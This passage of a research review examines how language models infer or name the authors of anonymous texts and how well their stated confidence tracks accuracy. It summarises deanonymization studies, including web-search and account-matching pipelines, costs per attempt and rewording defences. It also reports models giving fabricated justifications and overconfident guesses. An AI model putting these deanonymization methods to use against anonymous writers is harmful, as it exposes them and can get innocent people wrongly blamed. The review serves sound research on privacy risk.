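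When the real author was among the candidates, the classifier seemed fair. It was right roughly 85% of the time with four candidates and 70% with sixteen, whatever the mix of people. Wyss and Overdorf found no significant difference between groups in how often it misattributed someone's comments.

They then removed the real author from the candidates, so every answer had to be wrong. The classifier tended to choose someone similar. It attributed women's comments to other women more often than to men. It also attributed comments by members of Generation X, born from 1968 to 1972 in this study, to others of that generation more often than to people born around 2000. The generational pattern was clearer with 8 or 16 candidates than with four. Non-native speakers' comments were mostly attributed to other non-native speakers, especially when those speakers all had the same first language.

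These mistakes suggest that people in the same group write somewhat alike, even if the similarity is too weak to reveal one person's age or gender. Some of the similarity may come from shared topics, since the classifier saw whole comments. A language model might behave differently, especially if it can answer that none of the candidates fits.

The result still points to a risk in trying to identify a writer from a shortlist. Suppose the hospital manager compares the pharmacy comment with emails from ten employees, none of whom wrote it. A tool that must pick one of them is more likely to pick someone who shares the author's first language. If the author is Polish and only one of the ten employees is too, the manager may blame that employee and take the comment's missing articles as confirmation.

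## When can a model name the author?

The strongest models of late 2026 can often name the author of an unsigned text if they learned a lot about that person in training. They can rarely name anyone else unless they can search the web or compare accounts.

The main evidence comes from Desai and colleagues. They gave models one text at a time, without web access, a list of candidates or writing samples, and asked who wrote it. For Reddit comments, they asked for the username. The models also had to list their observations and state their confidence.

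The largest set of texts was 15,136 peer reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Six people, four of whom wrote the study, also contributed 398 of their own reviews. The other texts were recent and public: signed reviews from 47 journals, papers on language processing, fiction, and Reddit comments of at least 200 words. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the right author.

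| Texts | Number | Anthropic's Fable 5.2 | Anthropic's Opus 5.5 | Google's Gemini 4 Argon | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.4 | 48.8 | 37.7 | 22.3 | 5.4 |
| Contributed reviews | 398 | 56.0 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Recent papers | 120 | 46.2 | 34.7 | 31.7 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Recent fiction | 206 | 32.0 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 22.8 | 2.4 |
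| Recent Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Recent journal reviews | 1,559 | 21.4 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 5.7 |

Even with a list of all 3,342 ICML reviewers, a random guess would be right about 0.03% of the time. The rows differ in difficulty, since naming any co-author of a paper counted as correct, while a Reddit username had to match exactly. The scoring for ICML reviews accepted abbreviated first names and missing middle names, and Fable's score falls to 50.1% without that allowance.

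AI-written reviews explain the low scores on journal reviews. The AI-text detector Pangram labelled 770 of the 1,559 reviews as AI-written. Without those, Fable's accuracy was 39.3%, and it reached 78% on reviews from the *Nature* family of journals.

These figures will probably soon be out of date. Fable 5.2 came out less than two months after Opus 5.5 and identified nearly twice as many Reddit users.

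### Had the models seen the answers?

A model could do well on such a test by remembering a signed copy of the text. Desai and colleagues guarded against this. Nobody had ever published the names of the people who wrote the ICML reviews or the contributed ones, and all the other texts appeared after Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September 2026.

They used the release date because the reported "knowledge cutoff" usually covers only the first stage of training, and later stages may include newer text. Opus 5.5 therefore can't have seen any of the recent texts. This is slightly less certain for Fable 5.2, which came out about ten days after the collection ended, although its reported cutoff is June 2026. But Fable did better on the ICML reviews, whose authors it could not have memorised, than on the recent fiction or Reddit comments, so having seen the texts in training is unlikely to explain its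 success.

The researchers also removed bylines and similar giveaways, and they sent nearly all the texts through the models' programming interfaces instead of a chat app. In an early run through a coding tool, the model had quoted the account holder's email address while identifying a text that person wrote. Anyone who tests a chatbot on their own writing may be fooled too, since the app may already give the model their identity.

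Outsiders can't repeat the ICML result, because only one author of the study, who had helped run the conference, had permission to analyse those reviews. Desai and colleagues also did not check how many of the reviews cite the reviewer's own papers, and such citations make a reviewer much easier to name.

### Writers the model knows

Whether a model can name the author depends mostly on how much it has learned about them. On Reddit, accuracy rose steeply with the number of posts and comments the user had made in the same forum over a year.

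| Posts and comments in the forum | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| 1–50 | 12.8% | 7.2% |
| 51–200 | 33.1% | 18.4% |
| 201–500 | 53.6% | 29.0% |
| More than 500 | 68.9% | 36.0% |

Fable's overall score of 31% therefore depends on how many heavy posters were in the sample. If every user counts equally, it falls to 24%. The score also depends on the choice of forums. Desai and colleagues picked 32 likely to have long posts, mostly forums about programming, science or other academic subjects. Fable named the author of 79% of the comments in a forum about the programming language C++ but only 13% in one about anthropology, perhaps because AI companies train their models on more text about programming.

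The same pattern holds for fiction. Fable named the author of 4% of the stories by people with no profile on Goodreads, a website where readers rate books. It named the author of all 34 stories by people whose books had more than 10,000 ratings.

The best predictor of whether a model could name an author was the model's own rating of its familiarity with that person. Desai and colleagues gave a model only a name or username, asked for a rating from 0 to 3, and averaged two replies. Fable named the reviewer of 0% of the ICML reviews by people it rated 0 and 76% of those by people it rated 3.

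This rating worked better than counting posts. If we pick one Reddit account that Opus 5.5 identified and one that it did not, the identified account has the higher familiarity rating about 89% of the time, but the higher post count only 78% of the time. Being an eminent researcher hardly affected whether a reviewer was identified. The correlation between a reviewer's citations and Fable's success with their reviews was only 0.11. Fable's success had a correlation of 0.31 with how often the reviewer's name appeared near the name of a machine-learning conference in an open collection of training text.

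A model's rating of how familiar it is with an author is more useful to writers who want to know how exposed they are than to someone holding an anonymous text, because the rating requires the author's name. Asking the model to rate a name it has just proposed is no substitute, since models mostly propose familiar names and a wrong one may be rated as highly as the right one.

A low familiarity rating doesn't guarantee that a writer will stay anonymous, because extra reasoning can help a model retrieve weak memories. In a test on 216 Reddit accounts, 19 were only slightly familiar to Fable. Its accuracy on those rose from 8.4% at its lowest reasoning setting to 44.2% at its highest. It named about 90% of the very familiar accounts at every setting, and none of the unfamiliar ones until the highest setting, where it named 8%.

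### What gives the writer away

Longer texts are easier to attribute. Fable named the author of 4 of the 29 stories under 500 words and 13 of the 30 over 4,000 words. Among the contributed reviews, it identified the writers of 68% of ordinary reviews but only 31% of meta-reviews, which are much shorter. Length may not fully explain that gap, since only two of the six people had written meta-reviews.

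The most obvious clue in a review is a self-citation. Fable named the reviewer in 80% of the journal reviews that cited the reviewer's own work and in 17% of the rest. Desai and colleagues say they removed reviewers' names from these texts, but they also report that 82 of the 106 self-citing reviews list the reviewer's name in the citation. Fable may therefore have read some of the names in the reviews themselves.

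But self-citations can't explain most of the successes. The 106 reviews that contain them account for only about a quarter of the journal reviews that Fable attributed correctly. If self-citations were equally common in the ICML reviews, they would appear in about 7% of them, too few to produce a score of 55%, but they may be more common there.

A model might also name a paper's author just by knowing who works on its topic. Desai and colleagues tested this with Opus 5.5 on 34 recent papers that Pangram labelled human-written. They gave it either five keywords or the title and abstract, and asked for one junior and one senior researcher who work on the problem. For comparison, they gave it the full text and asked for the paper's likely junior and senior authors.

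| What Opus 5.5 saw | At least one correct name |
|---|---|
| Five keywords | 12% |
| Title and abstract | 53% |
| Full text | 76% |

Desai and colleagues rightly conclude that topic alone is not enough to identify an author. But Opus needed only the title and abstract for 18 of the 26 papers whose authors it could identify from the full text. Its success with the other eight doesn't show that it recognised anyone's style, because a full paper also contains citations, methods and data that point to a particular research group.

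The topic helped much less for reviews, which makes sense because many people are qualified to review any given paper. Opus guessed the reviewer correctly 28.4% of the time when it read the review, but only 2.0% of the time when it saw just the title and abstract of the reviewed paper. The useful evidence must have been in the review itself, although that includes the reviewer's opinions and technical interests as well as their style.

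### How far to trust a name

Stated confidence is unusually informative for this task, at least from the best models. The next table covers the recent public texts but not the ICML and contributed reviews. The figures for answers below 25% confidence are calculated from the other figures.

| Model | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Accuracy at 25% confidence or more | Accuracy below 25% confidence | Wrong at 80% confidence or more (share of all answers) |
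|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 17.5% | 27.0% | 86.6% | about 7% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 14.9% | 16.9% | 76.2% | about 4% | 0.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.9% | 10.9% | 52.2% | about 3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 22.3% | 14.8% | 52.6% | about 1% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.8% | 5.4% | 7.4% | under 1% | 5.1% |

Fable was underconfident. Its average confidence was about ten points below its accuracy, and the gap was wider among its more confident answers. A quarter of its answers had a confidence of at least 25%, and 87% of those were right. Average confidence across all answers was 17.5%, so the average for that quarter could be at most 17.5/0.25 = 70%, even if every other answer had a confidence of zero.

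DeepSeek, by contrast, was the least accurate model and by far the most confident, so a reader who trusted its percentages would accuse many innocent people. A rule like "believe any name with a confidence above 25%" would work fairly well for Fable but very badly for DeepSeek.

Fable's other answers, three quarters of the total, still usually included a name but were right only about 7% of the time. A reader who remembers the name and ignores the percentage will therefore be wrong most of the time, even with the best model.

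Repeating the question is not a reliable way to check a model's answer. Desai and colleagues ran Fable five times on each of the 1,240 Reddit comments, and it gave the same answer every time for 404 of them. That answer was right for 310 comments (77%) and wrong for the other 94.

Someone could also forge a familiar style. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a username and a forum and asked it to write two comments in that user's style. They then asked Opus who had written each one. For 74 of the 166 accounts that were familiar to Opus and that it had recognised from real comments, it attributed at least one of the fakes to the user. The test shows that an imitation can lead a model to name the wrong author confidently, though it doesn't show that people would be fooled.

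### Why an obscure writer should get "I don't know"

Suppose an anonymous pharmacist has never published anything and rarely posts. A model might correctly infer that the writer speaks Polish and lives in a European city with trams. It still couldn't name the writer, because it has never learned that this person exists. Any name it gives will belong to someone else, probably someone better known who writes about hospitals.

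The 87% accuracy of Fable's more confident answers does not carry over to this case, because it was measured on a sample that included many people familiar to Fable. In an invented example, a model confidently gives the correct name for 60% of texts by writers familiar to it, and confidently gives a wrong name for 1% of texts by everyone else. If half of the writers are familiar, its confident answers are right 98% of the time. If only one writer in 200 is familiar, they are right 23% of the time, because nearly all the texts now come from unfamiliar writers.

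Few people have written as much in public as a conference reviewer or a heavy Reddit poster, so most unsigned texts are probably closer to the second case. The pharmacy comment is also far shorter than the Reddit comments in the study. None of the study's results show that a model could name someone from so little text, so the accurate answer is "I don't know". A name offered "just as a guess" adds no information and may harm a stranger.

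### Searching the web and matching accounts

An obscure writer isn't necessarily safe, because some systems can look people up. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, studied models that search the web or compare large numbers of accounts. Unlike the models tested by Desai and colleagues, these systems usually start from a whole posting history instead of one text, and they rely more on what people say about themselves than on how they write.

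Such systems can decline to answer, so evaluating them requires two scores, recall and precision. Recall here is the share of findable people whom the system correctly identifies. Precision, as before, is the share of its answers that are right.

Lermen and colleagues tested whether a model could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages there. The researchers removed direct identifiers from summaries of the users' posts and gave the summaries to a model that could search the web. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly abstained on the rest. Its recall was 67% (226/338) and its precision was 90% (226/251). Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

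Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these people were easier to find than most because they had not been trying to hide. A more realistic test used interviews in which an AI asked scientists about their work. The publisher had partly redacted the interviews. The system named 11 of 33 scientists, and the researchers judged nine of those names correct, though they could not fully verify them.

They also tested matching without web access. Given a LinkedIn profile, the system had to find the same person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. A model summarised each account, a search found similar summaries, and a stronger model compared the best candidates. At 99% precision, the full system had a recall of 45.1%, compared with 4.4% for the search step alone. A method adapted from a well-known attack on anonymous film ratings had a recall of 0.1%.

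The amount of information also mattered in a test that used only Reddit users' opinions about films. Recall at 90% precision was 3.1% for people who had mentioned one film in both sets of posts, and 48.1% for people who had mentioned ten or more.

### Ranking matches in a tournament

A matching system needs to know which of its matches to trust. Lermen and colleagues tried a tournament for this on 5,000 Reddit users, whose older and newer comments they had separated by a gap of a year. The system first proposed a match for each set of older comments. A model then looked at two proposed matches at a time and judged which was more plausible. After each of 15 rounds, the system updated every match's rating r with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

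P(match i beats match j) = 1 / (1 + e^(rⱼ − rᵢ))

Two matches with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, and a match rated 2 points higher has about an 88% chance. The system accepts only the top matches in the final ranking.

The system identified about a third of the users at 99% precision when it used the tournament. This method avoids asking a model for a percentage, but the model's stated confidence worked just as well in the test on films. The tournament also needs many matches to compare, so it can't be used to judge a single name that a chatbot gives for a single comment.

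### When most people have no match

In those tests, everyone had a true match among the candidates. In real life, many people have no second account to find, and precision then depends on the share who do. Lermen and colleagues express this with a formula. With simpler symbols, it is

precision = πc / (πc + πw + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of people who have a match. Among them, the system names the right match for a share c (the recall) and a wrong one for a share w. Among people with no match, it still names someone for a share f. When the base rate π is low, even a tiny f can greatly reduce precision.

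Lermen and colleagues report that recall would stay at about 9% with 90% precision even if only one person in 10,000 had a match. That would require a false-match rate of no more than about one in a million among people without a match, but the researchers tested only 5,000 such people. The result must come from a threshold at which none of those 5,000 got a false match. The true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 5,000, which would put precision below 2%.

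Even if this estimate is wrong, models can often connect the accounts of people who have posted a lot about themselves, and newer models than those tested would probably do better.

### Other kinds of help

In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) combined a language model's reasoning with statistical measurements of style. They report high accuracy at attributing news articles, particularly when the system could also use a database.

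A shortlist of names also helps a model identify the author. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, models choosing among closely related experts picked a paper's author correctly 42% of the time, compared with 11% for human researchers.

### Rewording as a defence

Writers who want to stay anonymous might ask an AI to reword their text. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite each text twice, telling it to disguise the author's style but keep the content. The table shows how often Opus 5.5 still named the right author, averaged over the two versions.

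| Texts | Original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Contributed reviews | 41.2% | 15.6% |
| Reddit comments | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Journal reviews | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Fiction | 20.1% | 16.3% |
| Papers | 34.7% | 31.4% |

Rewording prevented more than 60% of the correct identifications for the contributed reviews, but only about 10% for papers. It probably has little effect on papers because their content is distinctive. The large drop for the contributed reviews suggests that much of the evidence of authorship was in their wording, although rewording can also remove small details of content.

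Rewording also protected well-known writers less. Of 34 stories by authors very familiar to Opus, it named the right author for 32 originals and for an average of 27.5 rewrites. Desai and colleagues did not run this test with Fable 5.2, which might name the right author for more of the rewrites.

Fable named the reviewer for 3.5% of the journal reviews that Pangram labelled AI-written, compared with 45.4% of those it labelled human-written. Letting an AI write most of the text may therefore conceal the writer better than having it reword a finished draft, but the two groups of reviewers may also differ in other ways, such as how well known they are.

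Zhang and Zhang propose a more targeted defence, in which a model generates an explanation of why a text points to a particular author, then uses it to guide the rewriting. They report that this makes authors harder to identify while preserving the meaning. It should work better than general rewording when the clues are habits of style, but will help less when the clue is something the writer wants to say.

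The pharmacist's comment has this problem. A chatbot could easily fix "related with", but removing the complaint about stock and the manager would defeat the purpose of the comment. The sentence about the last tram and the walk along the river isn't essential, and deleting it would probably do more than any change of style to keep colleagues from recognizing the pharmacist.

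## Does stated confidence show whether the model is right?

How well stated confidence shows whether a model is right depends on the question and the model. Fable 5.2's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy when it named authors, but for a trait such as age, a high percentage can tell readers almost nothing about whether the answer is right. In the most direct test so far, the model with the highest stated confidence was the least accurate.

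### Three exam answers

Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, used three short answers that community-college students wrote by hand for extra credit on a biology exam. The question was "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The writers were a boy of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45. The boy's answer is the most formal. He calls happiness a concept that people interpret in many ways and says he is unsure whether he is happy. The woman mentions her home, food and car, and the man jokes about ice-hockey season tickets.

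Lee asked six models to match the answers to the three ages and genders, using each label once, and to state a confidence for each match. Random matching would be right a third of the time. In another version, the models estimated the ages without any labels. Lee ran 1,081 sessions in all.

| Model | All matches right | Mean confidence | Boy's answer right, with labels | Boy's answer right, without labels | Correlation of confidence with being right |
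|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 92% | 26% | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 71% | 33% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 50% | 17% | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 19% | 0% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 19% | 0% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 10% | 0% | +0.02 |

Fable 5 was much more accurate than its stated confidence suggested, and DeepSeek V4 was much less accurate. The three weakest models usually attributed the boy's answer to the woman, apparently because they took formal, hedged writing as a sign of maturity. GPT-4o got every match wrong in 24 of 42 sessions. Random matching would do that in about 14, so GPT-4o was following a misleading pattern.

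Without the labels, even Fable 5 was usually wrong about the boy. Lee counted an estimate as correct if it was within three years of 17 or gave a range that included 17. Part of the drop occurs because estimating an age is harder than choosing among three widely spaced ones, but chatbot users usually ask for an estimate.

Small changes to the prompt also mattered. When Lee told Fable 5 that the answers came from "a community-college biology final", its accuracy fell from 94% to 69%. Calling them "a written survey" had no effect. Mentioning the college should have made little difference, because the models already had the three ages. Lee suspects the models treat a description of the setting as a claim about the people in it, but did not test this. Telling the models that writers adapt their style to their audience raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 63% to 84%, but did not detectably help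 the three weakest models.

The last column of the table, which pools four versions of the matching task, shows whether each model was more confident when it was right. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence (64%) was close to its accuracy (63%), but it was no more confident in right matches than in wrong ones, so its stated confidence could not help anyone decide which matches to believe. DeepSeek V4 stated nearly the same confidence every time. Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o were slightly more confident when they were wrong, so a user who checked only their least confident matches would have tended to check correct matches and miss errors.

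These correlations come from many repeated runs on the same three texts. If a model states slightly higher confidence in its hockey answer than in its others, and the hockey answer is wrong, its correlation here will be negative even if its confidence predicts accuracy well on thousands of other texts.

### What the models said afterwards

At the end of 603 sessions, Lee revealed the true labels and asked the models to explain their choices. DeepSeek V4 used a word such as "stereotype" or "stereotyping" in 68 of its 114 explanations, and it began 108 of them by thanking the user. In the passages Lee read, it criticised its own reasoning, for instance for treating enthusiasm for sport as adolescent. Yet it was the least accurate and most confident of the six models.

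DeepSeek's many mistakes can't fully explain its self-critical wording. GPT-4o was almost as inaccurate but used such words in only 2 of 114 explanations, and Grok used them in 5 of 113.

DeepSeek could not have learned from its explanations, because every session started afresh. Lee did not test whether an explanation would improve a second attempt in the same conversation. But a model can evidently describe a bias fluently and still be strongly affected by it, so a chatbot's apology for stereotyping a writer is no reason to trust its next guess.

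### Limits of the exam study

The three texts defy stereotypes by design, so the study tests exceptions. A model could fail on them and still guess age correctly 88% of the time on ordinary writing, in which case 88% confidence would be reasonable in general. There is little reason to think DeepSeek V4 is such a model, given how poorly other models compared speakers' ages in the podcast study. But Lee's results alone cannot rule it out, and Lee presents them as a case study rather than an estimate of how often models fail.

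The study covers one topic in one language. No people attempted the same task, so human readers may find it just as hard. Some samples are small, and Gemini's accuracy figure comes from only 17 sessions. AI tools Lee used for the analysis altered the answer key and invented a quotation, though Lee reports catching these errors by hand.

The study also had no formal ethics review. Lee had the idea for it after collecting the answers. Lee has no record that the writers consented to research and is now asking them for consent. Lee can no longer produce the signed originals, so outsiders cannot check the ages against them.

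### Hard questions and easy ones

Larger studies also find that models are overconfident, but mainly on hard questions. In their lifespan study, Michael and colleagues also tested the eleven models on trivia, reading, logic puzzles and spotting false answers. Overall, the models were 88% confident and right 79% of the time. They tended to be overconfident on the logic puzzles, where their average score was 58.6%, but nearly all were underconfident on easy science and reading questions. Psychologists have long seen this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect.

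The lifespan questions show most clearly that confidence changes less than accuracy, because they varied in difficulty but not in topic. When a guess had to be within one year of the truth, the models were 34.2% confident, but their true chance of being right was 9.6%. When it only had to be within 20 years, they were 80.5% confident and the true chance was 92.0%. Accuracy rose by 82 points from the hardest questions to the easiest, while confidence rose by only 46.

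Michael and colleagues explain the effect by treating confidence as a noisy signal of accuracy. If confidence responds too weakly to difficulty, it will be too high for hard questions and too low for easy ones, even if the model has no general bias towards overconfidence. Lee's results look similar. Accuracy differed by 71 points between the best and worst models, but mean confidence differed by only 24.

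Guessing an age from a few sentences is hard, so we should expect models to be overconfident when they do it. But difficulty can't fully explain overconfidence, because naming an author is also hard and Fable 5.2 was underconfident at it.

A model's stated confidence can be badly wrong and still be useful for ranking its answers. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick open mathematical conjectures that it thought it could probably settle. It gave itself a 62% chance on average over 87 conjectures but solved only nine, or 10%. It solved 4 of the 17 to which it had given at least a 75% chance, compared with 5 of the other 70. With only nine successes, that difference is uncertain. If it is real, someone with a record of such results could learn to read a stated 80% as roughly 25% and still choose the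 most promising problems. This correction would not help with DeepSeek V4's guesses about age, because its confidence was about the same whether it was right or wrong.

### Confidence from an expert role

People often begin a prompt by telling the model it is an expert, as Zhang and Salle did when they asked GPT-4 to act as a forensic linguist. Such a role can raise the model's confidence without improving its answers. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, had three models answer science questions as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. All three were more confident as experts and less confident as laymen, although their accuracy stayed about the same. Llama 3 and Claude 3 Sonnet were also less confident when playing a woman than when playing a man.

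These models are old, and the questions were not about profiling. It is still worth leaving out the expert role, or at least asking once with it and once without. If the role raises the percentage without changing the answer, the increase is not evidence about the writer.

### Does training cause overconfidence?

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, blame overconfidence on reward-based training. Models first learn to predict text, and companies then usually train them further by rewarding good answers. Suppose that adults wrote 60% of texts of a certain kind, and that a model answers "adult" with probability q. Training on prediction minimises the average penalty

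−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

which is smallest at q = 0.6, the true share. If the model instead earns one point for each correct answer, its average reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

which is largest at q = 1. The reward therefore teaches the model always to answer "adult", and its internal probability no longer reflects the 40% of cases in which that is wrong.

The argument is sound as far as it goes, but the experiment supports it only weakly. Xie and colleagues gave copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, different kinds of further training on the same questions. They measured expected calibration error, which sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

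ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

n_b is the number of answers in group b, and N is the total number of answers. They also measured how well confidence ranks answers, as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Further training | Calibration error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
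| None | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Imitating correct answers | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Rewards for good answers | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| Preferring one answer to another | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Training the model to imitate correct answers greatly improved its calibration. Further reward training also reduced the calibration error slightly, which Xie and colleagues attribute to higher accuracy. The experiment suggests how to repair calibration, but it doesn't show what damaged it, because the original model had already gone through reward training and the experiment had no model without that training for comparison.

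Xie and colleagues also measured confidence by the probabilities the model assigned to words, not by a percentage it wrote. The two can differ, so their theory does not directly explain the 88% that DeepSeek V4 stated. Fable 5 was underconfident in Lee's study, although it presumably went through reward training, as nearly all modern models do. Reward training therefore doesn't always make a model's stated confidence too high.

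The details of the reward may matter more. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CONF-PROFILE*, trained a model to infer the age, gender, occupation and other traits of people who use the video app Douyin, and to rate its confidence in each from 1 to 5. The model gained w points when a guess agreed with a vote among its own repeated answers and lost w points when it did not, where w rose with confidence from 0.2 to 1. If a guess agrees with the vote with probability a, the average reward is

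w × (2a − 1)

When a is above 0.5, the reward is largest at the highest confidence, so a model that is 55% sure maximizes its reward by claiming the same confidence as one that is 95% sure. The Brier score avoids this problem because an honest probability gives the best expected score.

When Li and colleagues let the model's current ratings set w, reward training rewarded the model for raising its own confidence, and it soon learned to inflate its ratings. Its guesses at the top level were right 61.9% of the time, hardly more than the 61.4% for all its guesses. When they used fixed ratings from an earlier copy of the model, reward training no longer rewarded the model for raising its confidence. Its top-level guesses were then right 77.1% of the time, compared with 64.8% for all its guesses.

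### Why naming may differ from guessing traits

One hypothesis is that naming an author depends on recall, which comes with an internal signal of whether the model has learned the answer, while guessing from a stereotype provides no such signal. A model can always link formal writing with adults, whether or not the link holds for a particular writer. No study seems to have tested this hypothesis directly.

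Some evidence supports the part about recall. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) describes patterns of activity inside models that indicate whether they recognise, for example, an athlete or a film. Changing these patterns could make a model refuse questions about things it knew or invent facts about things it did not. In Desai and colleagues' study, Fable 5.2 was right in all five runs for 92.7% of the Reddit comments by the users it rated most familiar, but for only 0.4% of those by users it rated unfamiliar. If such a signal exists for authors, it would be a good guide to accuracy. However, the recognition experiments gave the model a name, and recognising a person from unsigned text may work differently.

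Even if a model has a useful internal signal, its stated percentage may not reflect it. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models evaluate their answers while producing them and retrieve that evaluation when asked for their confidence, and that the evaluation contains information beyond the word probabilities. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), however, argues that stated confidence is often uninformative even when signals inside the model separate right answers from wrong ones, and calls this a "readout failure". DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which was very overconfident when naming authors, may be an example.

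Other evidence counts against the hypothesis, at least as a complete explanation. The reasoning models in the lifespan study predicted the deaths of imaginary people, whom they could not have recognised, yet their confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability. For the chat models, it was 0.48. So a model's confidence can closely track its chance of being right even when it recognises no one, perhaps if it has learned how much people vary.

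The comparison between names and traits is also confounded. A name is one of countless possible answers, which may push a model towards low confidence. With three age labels, a random guess has a one-in-three chance of being right. Lee's texts were also deliberate exceptions, and the naming study used newer versions of the models. A fairer test would ask one model for both the name and the age of many ordinary writers. If the hypothesis is right, the model's confidence about age should be much more informative for writers it recognises, because it may then know their age as a fact.

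### Getting better confidence

The simplest change is to ask for a probability for every option. In Lee's version, each model divided 100% among the three labels for each text. The spread of DeepSeek V4's probabilities implies that its top label got at most about 73% on average, well below the 88% confidence it gave when asked for a single label. For GPT-4o, the figure is at most about 62%, compared with 86%.

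Spreading probability across the labels made these models less extreme but no more accurate. DeepSeek's top choice was right 18% of the time, and the model gave the true label an average probability of 25%, less than the 33% it would have given by treating all three labels equally. Asking for a probability for every label is still useful because it shows the alternatives that a single answer leaves out.

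Xu and colleagues compared several methods on multiple-choice science questions at three levels of difficulty. The table gives GPT-4o's calibration error in percentage points, averaged over the nine combinations of subject and level.

| How GPT-4o gave its confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|
| Together with its answer | 23.2 |
| As probabilities for its best few guesses | 21.7 |
| As an average over three runs | 29.0 |
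| By estimating its score after answering ten questions | 17.9 |
| By estimating its score before answering ten questions | 13.2 |

Having the model estimate its accuracy before answering worked best overall, and it helped most on hard questions. It cut the error from 48.5 to 16.1 points in expert-level chemistry, but raised it from 2.9 to 6.1 in easy high-school biology. On 100 difficult open-ended questions, GPT-4o estimated before answering that it would get 25% right, and it got 36%. When it gave its confidence with each answer, its stated confidence was 87% and it got 31% right.

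A user could show a model ten short comments and ask it to estimate how many of the writers' first languages it will identify correctly. This might produce a lower estimate than asking about one comment after the model has answered "Polish", but nobody seems to have tried it. An estimate for all ten would also not show which answers are wrong.

Running a model repeatedly can reveal answers it reaches by chance, but not mistakes it makes consistently. DeepSeek V4 attributed the boy's answer to one of the two adults in 38 of 42 sessions, so a majority vote would have confirmed the error. In the Douyin study, a majority vote over ten runs raised precision only from 61.6% to 62.0%. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes an attempt to train a small model to state confidence that matches how often its runs agree. The planned version failed, and only a variation devised afterwards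 worked. Even if the method worked perfectly, the model would state high confidence in a stereotype it applied consistently.

Training a model to answer "unknown" deals more directly with limited evidence. Li and colleagues included this option for every trait and compared the results with questionnaires from 1,000 users. The next table shows how their final model did when they replaced every guess below a certain confidence level with "unknown".

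| Lowest confidence level accepted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.8% | 84.5% |
| 2 | 66.3% | 75.1% |
| 3 | 69.4% | 61.8% |
| 4 | 72.0% | 45.5% |
| 5 | 77.1% | 30.4% |

The model's guesses were more accurate when its confidence was higher, so confidence about traits is sometimes useful. But almost a quarter of its guesses at the highest confidence level were wrong. The model also had much more information than an unsigned comment provides, including keywords from videos that people had watched and sometimes an age or gender from their public profile.

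Special training can make a model's stated confidence much more accurate, at least on familiar kinds of questions. *Beveridge* (2026) describes models trained to give calibrated probabilities, with calibration errors of only 0.011 to 0.034 on most tests. General-purpose models in the same comparison gave 23% to 67% of their answers maximum confidence, so those answers can't be ranked against each other. But when one of the specially trained models classified customer-support requests, a subject outside its training, it gave 98.8% of its answers a confidence above 80%, and its accuracy was 88.3%. A model calibrated on exam essays could likewise be overconfident about a 32-word forum comment, so its percentages would need to be tested on such comments.

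## Is the model's explanation evidence for its conclusion?

A model's explanation is useful when it points to something in the text that a reader can check, but by itself it adds little evidence for the conclusion. The model draws its reasons from the same text as its answer, so a persuasive paragraph about Spanish grammar is not a second piece of evidence that the writer speaks Spanish. Some of the reasons may be false, and even the true ones may not have affected the model's answer.

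### GPT-4's reasons

Zhang and Salle asked GPT-4 to name the native language behind each of the 1,100 TOEFL11 essays and to justify its choice with examples from the text. The prompt required a guess, so GPT-4 had to give reasons even when it had little evidence. Zhang and Salle thought many of the explanations seemed reasonable, but others were plainly invented. They did not count the errors, because that would have required a study by language experts.

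The table shows five of the reasons they published, with the problem in each.

| Words GPT-4 cited | GPT-4's reason | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| "related with reality" | Spanish uses *con* for both "to" and "with" | "To" is usually *a* in Spanish. The better reason is that "related to" is *relacionado con*. |
| "Is important understand" | It translates the Italian *È importante capire* | The Spanish *Es importante entender* would lead to the same mistake. |
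| "horizon" | The writer misspelled "horizon" | The word is spelled correctly. |
| "affort" | Arabic speakers confuse "v" and "f" | Neither "affort" nor "effort" contains a "v". |
| "my fist job" | Spanish speakers put adjectives after nouns | The adjective is in the right place, and "fist" is a typo for "first". |

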